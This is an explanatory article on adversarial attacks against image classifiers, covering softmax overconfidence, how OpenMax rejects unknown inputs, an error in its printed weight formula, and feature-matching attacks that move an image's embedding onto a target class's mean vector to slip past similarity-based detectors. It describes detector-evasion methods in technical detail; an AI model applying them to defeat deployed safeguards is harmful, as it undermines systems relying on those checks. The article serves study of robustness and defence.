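# Attacks on deep feature embeddings that defeat OpenMax and other similarity-based confidence scores

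## Classifiers, embeddings and adversarial examples

A feature-embedding attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input, usually an image, to steer the internal numbers a neural network computes from it. Such attacks matter most when a system uses those numbers to decide whether to trust the network's answer. The best-known system of this kind is OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It compares an image's internal numbers with averages from training images and can answer "unknown" when they are too far apart.

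### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a label from a fixed list of classes. A deep neural network does this in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and passes the output to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

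An input's embedding at a chosen layer is the vector of numbers that the layer computes for it. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe how early layers usually respond to shapes and colours and later ones to parts of objects, until the embedding is abstract enough for a simple linear rule to separate the classes. Two photographs of a panda from different angles may have little in common pixel by pixel and still have embeddings that are close together at a late layer.

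There is some evidence that these spaces carry meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked random directions in a layer's embedding space and found the unseen images that scored highest along each. The images in each group shared visible features, such as a round upper stroke in handwritten digits, and so did the images that scored highest on a single unit of the network. The researchers concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than its individual coordinates, so distance in the space is a tempting measure of how similar two images are.

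The last embedding before the output has one number per class. These are the class scores, or logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative.

### Softmax and its missing answer

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the scores 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for school bus. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. People usually read the largest probability as the classifier's confidence.

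Subtracting ten from every score gives −8, −9 and −10. Scores that low might well mean that nothing in the picture matched any class, but the probabilities don't change, and panda stays at 67%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so softmax cannot answer "none of these". Multiplying the original scores by ten raises panda to 99.995%, although the order of the classes stays the same.

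A classifier can therefore assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network assigned a digit to 98.35% of them with a probability above one half, and its average confidence on those images was 92.8%.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved more generally that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its scores are a linear function of the input within each one. A straight line outward from the origin eventually stays inside a single region.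 From there, the gaps between the scores keep growing with distance, and softmax turns these growing gaps into a probability that approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so for images it explains a tendency toward high confidence without guaranteeing it.

Softmax probabilities are misleading as estimates of the chance that a prediction is right, but they still rank inputs fairly well, at least when nobody has built the inputs to deceive the classifier. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also found that a digit classifier gave noise images high probabilities, 91% on average. But when they paired a real test digit with a noise image at random, the real digit had the higher probability about nine times in ten.

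### Four things to keep apart

To make an **adversarial example**, an attacker takes a real picture that the network classifies correctly and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the network's label. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an invisible change, the photograph still shows a panda, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

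A **fooling image** is a picture that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents fooling images that networks classify with 99% confidence or more, including television static classified as a motorcycle. Most of the images came from an evolutionary search, which mutates pictures at random and keeps the ones that score highest.

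An **out-of-distribution (OOD) input** is an input of a kind that the training data did not contain. It need not be malicious. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to an app that classifies food. The photograph is ordinary, but none of the app's food labels is correct for it.

**Open-set recognition** is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while identifying inputs from any other class as unknown. For example, an open-set system trained on the digits 0 to 5 should still read those digits correctly but answer "unknown" when shown a 7. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formalises this by numbering the known classes 1 to $K$ and putting everything else into class $K+1$, which has no training examples. In practice, as *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes, the system gives each input probabilities over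 the known classes and a separate score for whether it belongs to any of them. The attacks on OpenMax target this separate score.

Open-set recognition, OOD detection and adversarial examples overlap somewhat. Yang and colleagues regard the first two as largely the same problem, tested differently. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers tend to bring in a second dataset. Yang and colleagues treat adversarial examples separately, because changing the panda's pixels does not change its class. An open-set system that labelled the altered panda "unknown" would still be wrong, but that answer would be much safer than "gibbon".

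### How a gradient shows which pixels to change

Random changes to an image are a poor way to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth that size, computed for the particular network, reduced accuracy to zero.

The computation relies on the input gradient. For each pixel, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the input gradient is the list of those rates for all the pixels. It comes from the same procedure that training uses, called backpropagation. Training holds the image fixed and asks how the loss depends on the weights; an attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how it depends on the pixels. In the simplest method, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast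 gradient sign method, the attacker keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. To obtain one particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label into the loss and moves the pixels the opposite way, so that the loss falls.

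Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear score, $w \cdot x$, to explain why changes too small to see have such a large effect. Here $x$ holds the pixel values and $w$ holds one weight for each. If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the value used in the panda example, and an average weight size of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. In softmax, this multiplies the odds of the class by more than 30,000 if the other scores don't change. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel.

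The same tool makes fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all the training pictures plus a little noise, and followed the gradient of one class's probability upward until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were still mostly unrecognisable. An attacker can use the same method to raise or lower any quantity that the network computes from the pixels by smooth steps, not just class scores, because every such quantity has an input gradient.

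### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs access to the network to compute these gradients directly. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) makes the usual distinction between a black-box attacker, who observes only the network's inputs and outputs, and a **white-box attacker**, who also has its weights, activations and gradients. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, since Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples built for one network also mislead others, including some trained on different data.

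*AuxBlocks* (2019) calls an attacker static if they have the full model but are unaware of any protection around it. An **adaptive attacker** also knows about the protection and designs the attack to get past it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that an adaptive attack comes after the defence is complete, so the defender cannot adjust the defence in response. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to static attacks necessary but not sufficient, and urges anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break that specific defence. A confidence score that flags every ordinary adversarial example may do so only because those examples were designed to change the label, not to evade the score.

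### Confidence from resemblance

An obvious way to fix softmax is to add a class for rubbish inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by retraining networks with fooling images as a separate class, then searching for new fooling images. On a large set of natural photographs, the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On handwritten digits, the search still found unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence, even after fifteen rounds of retraining. Bendale and Boult also object to the approach in principle, because nobody can collect examples of everything a system might meet.

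Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that a classifier learns boundaries that divide the whole space of possible images among its classes. The region classified as "panda" may be vastly larger than the region containing the training pandas. A point deep inside the larger region gets a confident "panda" label even if no training image was near it, because softmax doesn't take into account where the training images were.

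A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its distance from stored points, and the score falls as the distance grows. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network assigns almost equal probability to every class when an input is far enough from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network on the same kind of random noise that had fooled their digit classifier, and it made no confident mistakes. Their fast gradient method raised the network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. However, these networks compare raw pixels and generalise badly.

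Similarity-based confidence methods store embeddings of training examples, or a summary of them, and assign high confidence to a prediction when the new input's embedding is close to those of examples the network classified correctly. OpenMax uses averages taken only from correctly classified examples. Other methods look up individual neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel count a prediction as credible only if the training data support it, which they check layer by layer. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) computes a "trust score" from the agreement between the classifier and a modified nearest-neighbour rule, and reports that the score identified correct and incorrect predictions with higher precision than the classifier's own confidence.

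In principle, a similarity-based score addresses each complaint against softmax. It can be low for every class at once, which allows the answer "none of these". It falls with distance from the training data. It may even catch adversarial examples, because raising one class score tends to make the rest of the embedding unusual. Bendale and Boult argued that, to get past OpenMax on a network with 1,000 classes, an attacker would need a high score for the target class and plausible scores for the other 999. They hoped that any image meeting these conditions would also look right to a person.

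Similarity-based confidence scores assume that distance between a network's features reflects visual likeness, which was already in some doubt. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that this distance is a flawed measure of likeness if images that people can't tell apart land in different classes. They were concerned with images that look alike but have distant features, whereas a similarity-based score is vulnerable to images that look different but have nearby features. The guarantee for RBF networks doesn't rule this out, because it concerns distance between inputs, and these scores use distance between features computed by the network under attack. That distance is usually a smooth function of the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to the input. An attacker who has that gradient can manipulate the distance directly instead of targeting the class score, an approach known as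 feature matching.

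## How OpenMax rejects inputs far from its training data

OpenMax replaces softmax at the end of a trained network without changing the network's weights. Bendale and Boult describe it as two algorithms. The calibration algorithm runs once over the training images and builds a small statistical model of each class. The scoring algorithm runs on every new image and uses those models to calculate how much of each class score to keep and how much to move to "unknown".

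Both algorithms work on the activation vector, the list of class scores just before softmax. Bendale and Boult treat these scores together as a record of which classes the image resembles. A picture of a hammerhead shark, for example, also gets fairly high scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low scores for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult hypothesise that this pattern is fairly consistent within most classes. If so, an image with a high score for "hammerhead" but the wrong pattern across the other classes would be suspect, however high its softmax probability.

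### Averaging the correctly classified examples

For each class $j$, the calibration algorithm takes the training images that the network classified correctly and averages their activation vectors:

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} v(x_{i,j}),$$

where $v(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$ and $n_j$ is the number of correctly classified images in the class. The result, $\mu_j$, is the class's **mean activation vector (MAV)**. The notes that Bendale and Boult released with their code give an example of the numbers involved. One class had 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly, so its MAV is an average over those 1,224 images.

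The algorithm leaves out the other 76 because its purpose is what Bendale and Boult call meta-recognition, which means judging whether a recognition system has classified an input correctly. The MAV describes the scores that the network produces when it is correct, and including scores from a shark image misclassified as a submarine would make that description less accurate.

Bendale and Boult acknowledge that one average per class is a crude summary. For example, a baseball on a desk and a baseball leaving a pitcher's hand may score differently on related classes because their surroundings differ. They argue that viewpoint should matter less, since a network that recognises sharks from any angle should give similar scores to a shark seen from the side and one with its jaws open. They leave models with several averages per class to future work.

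### Finding the edge of a class

The algorithm next measures the distance from each correctly classified vector to its MAV. In their experiments, Bendale and Boult used a weighted combination of Euclidean (straight-line) distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance alone would be a poor safeguard because it is zero for vectors such as (10, 6, 0) and (20, 12, 0), which point in the same direction but are 11.7 apart in a straight line. In tests reported in their supplement, the combination did slightly better than either distance alone.

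OpenMax needs to turn these distances into a rule for when an input is too far from a class. The rule has to differ between classes, because the activation vectors of some classes are more scattered than those of others. Fitting a curve to all 1,224 distances of a class is not ideal, because most of them come from typical images and carry little information about the edge of the class, which is what matters when deciding whether to reject an input.

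Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central result is that, under broad conditions, the largest values in big samples tend towards one of a few standard families of curves, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. A statistician can therefore model the edge of a distribution without knowing the shape of its middle. Earlier work on meta-recognition had found that the extreme scores of recognition systems follow one of these families, the Weibull distribution. Bendale and Boult applied the idea to distances between activation vectors instead of final scores.

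They did not apply it directly to the network's output because softmax rescales the scores, which makes a fit to its probabilities meaningless. The raw score of a single class is no better, because fooling images reach high scores despite being far from the training data.

For each class, the algorithm fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances only. The fit gives a probability that an input at distance $d$ from the MAV is an outlier:

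$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right] \quad \text{for } d > \tau_j,$$

and zero for smaller distances. Here $\tau_j$ sets where the curve starts, $\lambda_j$ stretches it and $\kappa_j$ controls how sharply it rises. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which applies OpenMax to sound recordings, offers a helpful interpretation. The Weibull curve represents the greatest divergence from the average that members of the class might show, and $F_j(d)$ is the chance that this maximum is smaller than the divergence of the new input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) similarly describes the method as estimating the probability that a test input is an extreme of its class.

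Bendale and Boult chose to count the 20 largest distances, a number they call the tail size. For the class with 1,224 correct examples, this is the most distant 1.6%. They tried sizes from 10 to 50 and found that with larger tails, OpenMax rejected more images from unknown classes and more fooling images. Beyond 20, however, it also rejected too many genuine images, and its overall performance fell. This makes sense because a larger tail includes images closer to the average, so fairly ordinary distances begin to count as extreme under the fitted curve.

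### Moving part of the score to "unknown"

For a new image, the scoring algorithm computes the activation vector and ranks the classes by score. It then measures the distance from this vector to the MAV of each of the top $\alpha$ classes, with $\alpha = 10$ in the experiments. OpenMax uses these distances to check whether the classes that the network already scores highly are plausible. It doesn't search for the nearest MAV, which may not belong to the highest-scoring class.

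Each of these classes receives a weight. Writing $s(i)$ for the class in $i$-th place, the weight is

$$\omega_{s(i)} = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_{s(i)}\big(d_{s(i)}\big).$$

An input close to the MAV has an outlier probability near zero and a weight near one. The weight falls as the distance grows. The fraction in front of $F$ reduces this effect for lower-ranked classes. It decreases from 0.9 for the top class to zero for the tenth, because Bendale and Boult expect the outlier probability to be meaningful only for the first few classes. Classes outside the top ten keep a weight of one.

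The algorithm multiplies each score by its weight and adds up everything that this removes. The total becomes the score of a new class, number 0, which stands for "unknown":

$$\hat v_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,(1-\omega_j).$$

OpenMax redistributes the scores without changing their sum, then applies ordinary softmax to the $N+1$ revised scores to get the final probabilities. The probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to one, so "none of these" becomes a possible output.

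OpenMax labels an input "unknown" if class 0 has the highest probability or if the winning class has a probability below a threshold, $\epsilon$. The threshold catches unknown images whose scores are low overall but follow a familiar pattern. For example, an image of a shark species missing from the training data may produce a weak version of the usual shark scores that is too close to a MAV for the distance check to reject.

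Bendale and Boult considered a simpler design that rejects any input whose outlier probability exceeds a fixed limit, but they found the limit hard to set because the right value depends on which unknown things the system will encounter. The gradual reweighting still requires choosing the tail size, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. They suggest trying combinations on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes. OpenMax performed worse with $\alpha$ below 10, and raising $\alpha$ above 10 made almost no difference, probably because classes further down the ranking have very small scores.

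The defaults don't always work on other data. *VAEMax* (2024) applies OpenMax to network traffic, where the known classes are familiar kinds of traffic and the unknowns are new attacks. It adds an "attenuation rate" to the scoring formula because, without it, the system classified all traffic as unknown.

### A small example

Suppose a network has three classes, A, B and C, and the MAV of class A is (10, 6, 0), so images of A typically score 10 for A, 6 for the related class B and 0 for C. For simplicity, assume that the distance $d$ to the MAV is Euclidean, that the outlier probability is $F(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/4)^2}$, and that OpenMax multiplies only the top score by $1 - F(d)$.

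A genuine picture of A has the scores (9.5, 5.5, 0.5). Each score differs from the MAV by 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, and the outlier probability is 4.6%. OpenMax moves 0.44 of A's 9.5 points to "unknown", which leaves 9.06. Softmax over 0.44, 9.06, 5.5 and 0.5 gives A a probability of 97.2%, compared with 98.2% before the adjustment.

An attacker who only wants a high softmax probability might produce the scores (16, −8, −8). Softmax assigns all but about one part in 13 billion of the probability to class A. But the scores differ from the MAV by 6, 14 and 8, a distance of 17.2, so the outlier probability is practically 100%. OpenMax therefore moves class A's 16 points to "unknown" and rejects the input.

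| Scores for A, B, C | Distance to MAV of A | Outlier probability | Revised score of A | Score of "unknown" | Softmax for A | OpenMax answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9.5, 5.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 4.6% | 9.06 | 0.44 | 98.2% | A, with 97.2% |
| (16, −8, −8) | 17.2 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | 16.00 | over 99.99% | unknown, with over 99.99% |

Most of the second vector's distance from the MAV comes from its scores for B and C. Its score for A is 6 too high, which alone would put it only 6 away. An image of A should look somewhat like B, and this one doesn't.

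Between these extremes, the adjustment can change the label without rejecting the input. An input with scores (10, 6, 3) is 3 away from the MAV and has an outlier probability of 43%. Class A drops to 5.7 and "unknown" gets 4.3, so class B wins with its unchanged score of 6. In a similar real case from Bendale and Boult, softmax correctly labelled a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labelled it an ambulance with a probability of 0.45.

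### An error in the printed formula

The weight formula above is not the one that Bendale and Boult printed. Their line 3 is

$$\omega_{s(i)}(x) = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\|x - \tau_{s(i)}\|}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}\right].$$

The formula should use the probability that the input is an outlier, but the exponential is the probability that it is *not*. As the distance grows, the exponential shrinks to zero and the weight rises to one, so a distant input keeps its full score while a typical one loses most of it. In the three-class example, using the exponential in place of $F$ would make OpenMax reject the genuine picture as unknown with 97% probability and accept the exaggerated vector with almost 100% probability. The printed line also subtracts $\tau$ from the input, although it should be subtracted from the distance.

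Bendale and Boult's 2015 preprint, the 2016 conference version and the copy on their laboratory's website all contain this line, so anyone who implements OpenMax from the printed algorithm alone will build a detector that works backwards. The line is almost certainly a mistake. The papers' text bases rejection on $F$, the Weibull cumulative probability of the distance. The released code multiplies each top score by one minus the product of the Weibull score and the rank factor, which matches the corrected form. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), which extends the method, also describes the Weibull cumulative probability as the core of the rejection step.

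### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2012 competition version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. They used a public, pretrained copy of AlexNet, an early deep image network whose top prediction is correct for about 57% of the competition's validation images. The network processes ten crops of each image, so they kept a separate MAV and Weibull model for each crop and averaged the ten sets of probabilities.

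The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from about 360 classes that were in the 2010 competition but not the 2012 one, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, 15 for each known class. OpenMax was mainly compared with ordinary softmax plus a threshold, which labels an image "unknown" when its highest probability is too low.

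OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax with no threshold. Adding a threshold to softmax therefore gave about two-thirds of the total improvement. Bendale and Boult also report the F-measure, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a system misclassifies known images or accepts unknown ones. OpenMax scored 0.595, while an earlier open-set method, a linear classifier on the same activation vectors, scored 0.407.

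OpenMax's advantage over softmax was much larger for fooling images than for photographs of unknown classes. Softmax classified one fooling image as a baseball with a probability of 1.0, while OpenMax gave that class a probability of 0.00. For a photograph of rocks that the network also classified as a baseball, the probability was 0.15 with softmax and 0.17 with OpenMax. Some unknown classes were also very close to known ones, and OpenMax labelled a subway train "streetcar" with a probability of 0.64, higher than softmax's 0.52. Fooling images made up almost a fifth of the test set, so the figure of 3,450 would probably have been smaller with a more ordinary mix of images.

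OpenMax also rejected some images of known classes that softmax had classified correctly. For example, softmax identified a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected it. However, Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected known images that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects in them. One training picture labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep, and the network's top class was "jeep". OpenMax rejected the whole picture but accepted a crop of the lizard as an agama and a crop of the vehicle as a jeep. This observation is informal, but it suggests that distance from a MAV can help to flag misclassified images of known classes as well as images of unfamiliar classes.

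Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images before OpenMax existed. They designed the images to raise a network's softmax probability, not to get past a distance check, so the test only measures how well OpenMax resists attacks that aren't adapted to it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult also offer a mathematical guarantee based on **open space risk**. Earlier work on open-set recognition had defined this as the risk of giving a known label to an input far from all known training samples. The definition did not specify how to measure distance, or in what space.

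Softmax does not limit this risk in the space of activation vectors. The vector (16, −8, −8) is already well outside the normal range, and softmax would label (1,600, −800, −800) with even more confidence.

Their Theorem 1 states that a network with OpenMax in place of softmax is an open-set recognition function, meaning that it manages open space risk. The proof relies on a *compact abating probability*, which is a probability of belonging to a class that falls as the distance from the training data grows. If a system accepts only inputs for which this probability exceeds some positive threshold, the accepted region can't extend indefinitely. The Weibull outlier probability $F$ rises with distance, so the weight $\omega$ falls with it, and theorems from the same authors' earlier work then supply the conclusion. (The printed proof has $1-\omega$ falling with distance, which repeats the error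 in line 3.)

Even with the correct formula, the proof fails for negative scores. It relies on a smaller weight always moving score away from the class and towards "unknown", but multiplying a negative score by a weight near zero *raises* it. In the three-class example, the scores (−8, −9, −10) lie 25.5 away from the MAV of A, so the weight is practically zero. The score of A rises from −8 to about 0, while "unknown" receives −8. OpenMax then gives A a probability of 99.95%, compared with 67% under softmax. Trained classifiers usually give their top class a positive score, so this probably made little difference on ImageNet, but the theorem needs to include a positive score as a condition.

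A more important limit is that OpenMax manages open space risk, in Bendale and Boult's words, "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector. The theorem restricts which activation vectors OpenMax accepts, but not which images can produce them. The network reduces the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image to 1,000 scores, so at almost any image, at least 149,528 independent directions of small pixel change leave all the scores the same, to a first approximation. A wide variety of images can produce activation vectors in a small region around a MAV, and the theorem does not require those images to look like members of the class.

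Bendale and Boult chose this space because they hoped to find a layer where adversarial examples, fooling images and unknown classes would all be far from the training data. A check on pixel distance would miss adversarial examples, since each is very close to a real photograph in pixels. Their hope is reasonable for images made without taking that layer into account.

### The argument from 999 other classes

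Bendale and Boult's reasoning about deliberate attacks starts from how people usually make fooling images. A search that maximises one class's softmax probability can raise that class's score or lower all the others. They saw signs of this in their fooling images, whose activation vectors had many regions of unusually low scores. The vector (16, −8, −8) shows the same pattern on a small scale.

To pass OpenMax on ImageNet, an image needs plausible scores for the 999 other classes as well as its predicted class. Similarly, an input in the three-class example needs about 6 for B and 0 for C, as well as 10 for A, to pass as A. Bendale and Boult concluded that this requirement greatly reduces the space of successful adversarial and fooling images.

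"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" illustrates this with one adversarial example, a picture of a hammerhead shark with nearly invisible changes. The network labeled it "scuba diver" with a softmax probability of 0.32, while OpenMax labeled it "unknown" with a probability of 0.49. After a slight blur, OpenMax labeled the picture a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

They also found that the defence fails when two classes have similar score patterns. An attacker who turns a hammerhead into a great white shark, or the reverse, hardly has to disturb the rest of the vector, so OpenMax will accept the result. It will also accept real photographs of unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, such as the subway train. How well OpenMax resists adversarial examples therefore depends on which pairs of classes the attacker chooses. If the pairs are random, most will be far apart and OpenMax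 will probably reject the images, but it will accept them if the classes are similar.

Bendale and Boult said they left adversarial images out of their experiments because of this dependence. They knew of no meaningful distribution of such images to sample from, and any result would mostly have reflected their own choice. In the later attack paper, *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) write that Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on both adversarial and fooling images and reported the results. The original paper explicitly contradicts this for adversarial images, even though Boult was an author of both. Its only evidence on adversarial images is the hammerhead picture and the argument about the other 999 classes.

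That argument assumes that having many requirements makes an attack difficult, which is true for someone who adjusts one class score at a time without knowing what the others should be. But the MAV lists a suitable value for all 1,000 scores, and an attacker with the network and its training images can compute it. For AlexNet, attackers didn't even need to compute the MAVs, because Bendale and Boult offered them for all 1,000 classes as a download. An attacker can use the whole MAV as the target for feature matching, as Rozsa and colleagues did with a method called LOTS.

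## How an attack moves an embedding to a chosen target

An attacker who can compute gradients can adjust all 1,000 scores together by reducing a single quantity, the distance between the image's embedding and a target vector. Backpropagation gives the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel in one pass.

### A target instead of a label

A **feature-matching attack** needs an original image $x_o$, a layer that computes an embedding $f(x)$, and a target vector $t$ of the same length as the embedding. The attacker looks for an image $x$ that makes

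$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - f(x)\|^2$$

small while $x$ stays close to $x_o$. The factor of one half only tidies up the gradient. Versions of the attack differ in how they keep $x$ close to the original, where $t$ comes from and when the search stops.

An attack on the classification loss, by contrast, can end at any embedding that gives the target label the highest score. That embedding may be far from those of real images, as with the scores (16, −8, −8).

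*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) notes that most existing attacks optimise an objective based on the class scores or softmax output, without specifying how the embeddings inside the network should change. Its own attack corrupts the features at every layer, but it isn't feature matching because it has no target. It moves an embedding away from its own class without bringing it near another, and an attacker needs to do both to pass a similarity check under a wrong label.

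Feature matching was used before deep networks were attacked this way, so learned features did not create the problem. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) credits Tatu and colleagues with showing that small changes can make any two images nearly identical in SIFT features, a hand-designed description of local image patterns.

### Borrowing another image's embedding

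Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the attack for deep networks. They take the target from a second picture, the guide image $I_g$, and make small changes to a source image $I_s$ until the two embeddings nearly agree:

$$\min_{I}\ \|f_k(I) - f_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

where $f_k$ is the embedding at layer $k$. The second expression limits the largest change to any single pixel value. In most experiments $\delta$ was 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out a practical difference from earlier attacks, which is that the attacker supplies a guide image and a layer and never has to name a label.

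Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every variable within set limits. In an example from their supplement, an altered photograph of a car looks like the original, but its activations are almost identical to those of a photograph of a dog.

Most of the tests used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. On 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, with the target set at FC7, the last layer before the class scores, Caffenet never gave the altered image its original label. It gave the guide's label in 95% of cases, although the attack's objective does not include any label. Other networks, including GoogLeNet, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

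The images worked less well on networks other than the one Sabour and colleagues had made them for. On average, another network misclassified 54% of them, but usually not as the guide's class. An attacker without a network's weights might therefore make it misclassify images, but could not count on getting a particular wrong answer.

### How natural the embeddings look

A similarity-based score depends on where the embedding ends up, so the more important experiments in Sabour and colleagues measured the distance from the altered image's embedding to the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source and guide embeddings. At FC7, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers, the average fraction was 0.32 with a pixel limit of 5, 0.12 with a limit of 10 and 0.05 with a limit of 25. The attack was much weaker near the input. At the second convolutional layer, a limit of 10 left 0.66 of the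 distance.

For 71% of the pairs on Caffenet, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest training images at FC7, and for 95% they shared at least two. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images from the source's class typically are to each other.

An embedding could lie close to the guide and still be unusual, for example if it sat slightly to one side of the embeddings of all natural images. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this, using 15 of each guide's 20 nearest neighbours as a reference group. In the first, they fitted a flat Gaussian surface to the reference group, centred on the guide, and calculated how likely each embedding was under that model. In the second, they measured the directions from each embedding to the members of the reference group. These directions are roughly the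 same if the embedding is far outside the group, but point all around if it is inside.

In each test, Sabour and colleagues compared the altered images with the guide's other five close neighbours and with natural images somewhat further away, ranked 41st to 50th. The altered images scored like natural ones, and the researchers concluded that the altered images' embeddings are inliers. Changing the guide from a training image to a validation image made little difference.

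By contrast, the embeddings of adversarial examples made with a classification loss were not close to their nearest neighbours, and the Gaussian model fitted around those neighbours described them poorly. Feature-matching images also shared fewer active units with their source images. At FC7, the overlap was 12%, compared with 39% for images made to change the label. At the first convolutional layer, the overlaps were 78% and 94%, respectively.

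These results bear directly on OpenMax's argument that raising one class's score leaves the scores for the other 999 looking unusual. Sabour and colleagues found something similar for attacks on the label, then built an attack without that side effect. The first version of their paper dates from November 2015, the same year as the OpenMax preprint. They did not test OpenMax or any other detector, and they left to future work whether a model could learn to recognise such images.

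When the attack matched a late layer, images reconstructed from that layer's embedding resembled the guide, but those reconstructed from earlier layers still looked more like the source. A defender might therefore be able to detect the attack by checking earlier layers, since an attack on one layer does not necessarily make the whole network's activity look natural.

### Why one large step is not enough

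Goodfellow and colleagues explained ordinary adversarial examples by treating the network as nearly linear. To test whether that explanation also covers feature matching, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, solved the same problem, and checked the result on the real network. The distance to the target embedding never fell below 80% of its original value, whereas the full method reduced it to 50% or less at most of the layers they tried. The direction that brings the embedding closer evidently changes as the image changes, so an attacker has to keep recomputing the gradient.

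The attack also does not depend on what the network learned in training. With a pixel limit of 10, the average remaining fraction at FC7 was 0.12 for both the trained Caffenet and a copy with random orthogonal weights, and 0.26 for a copy with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be largely responsible.

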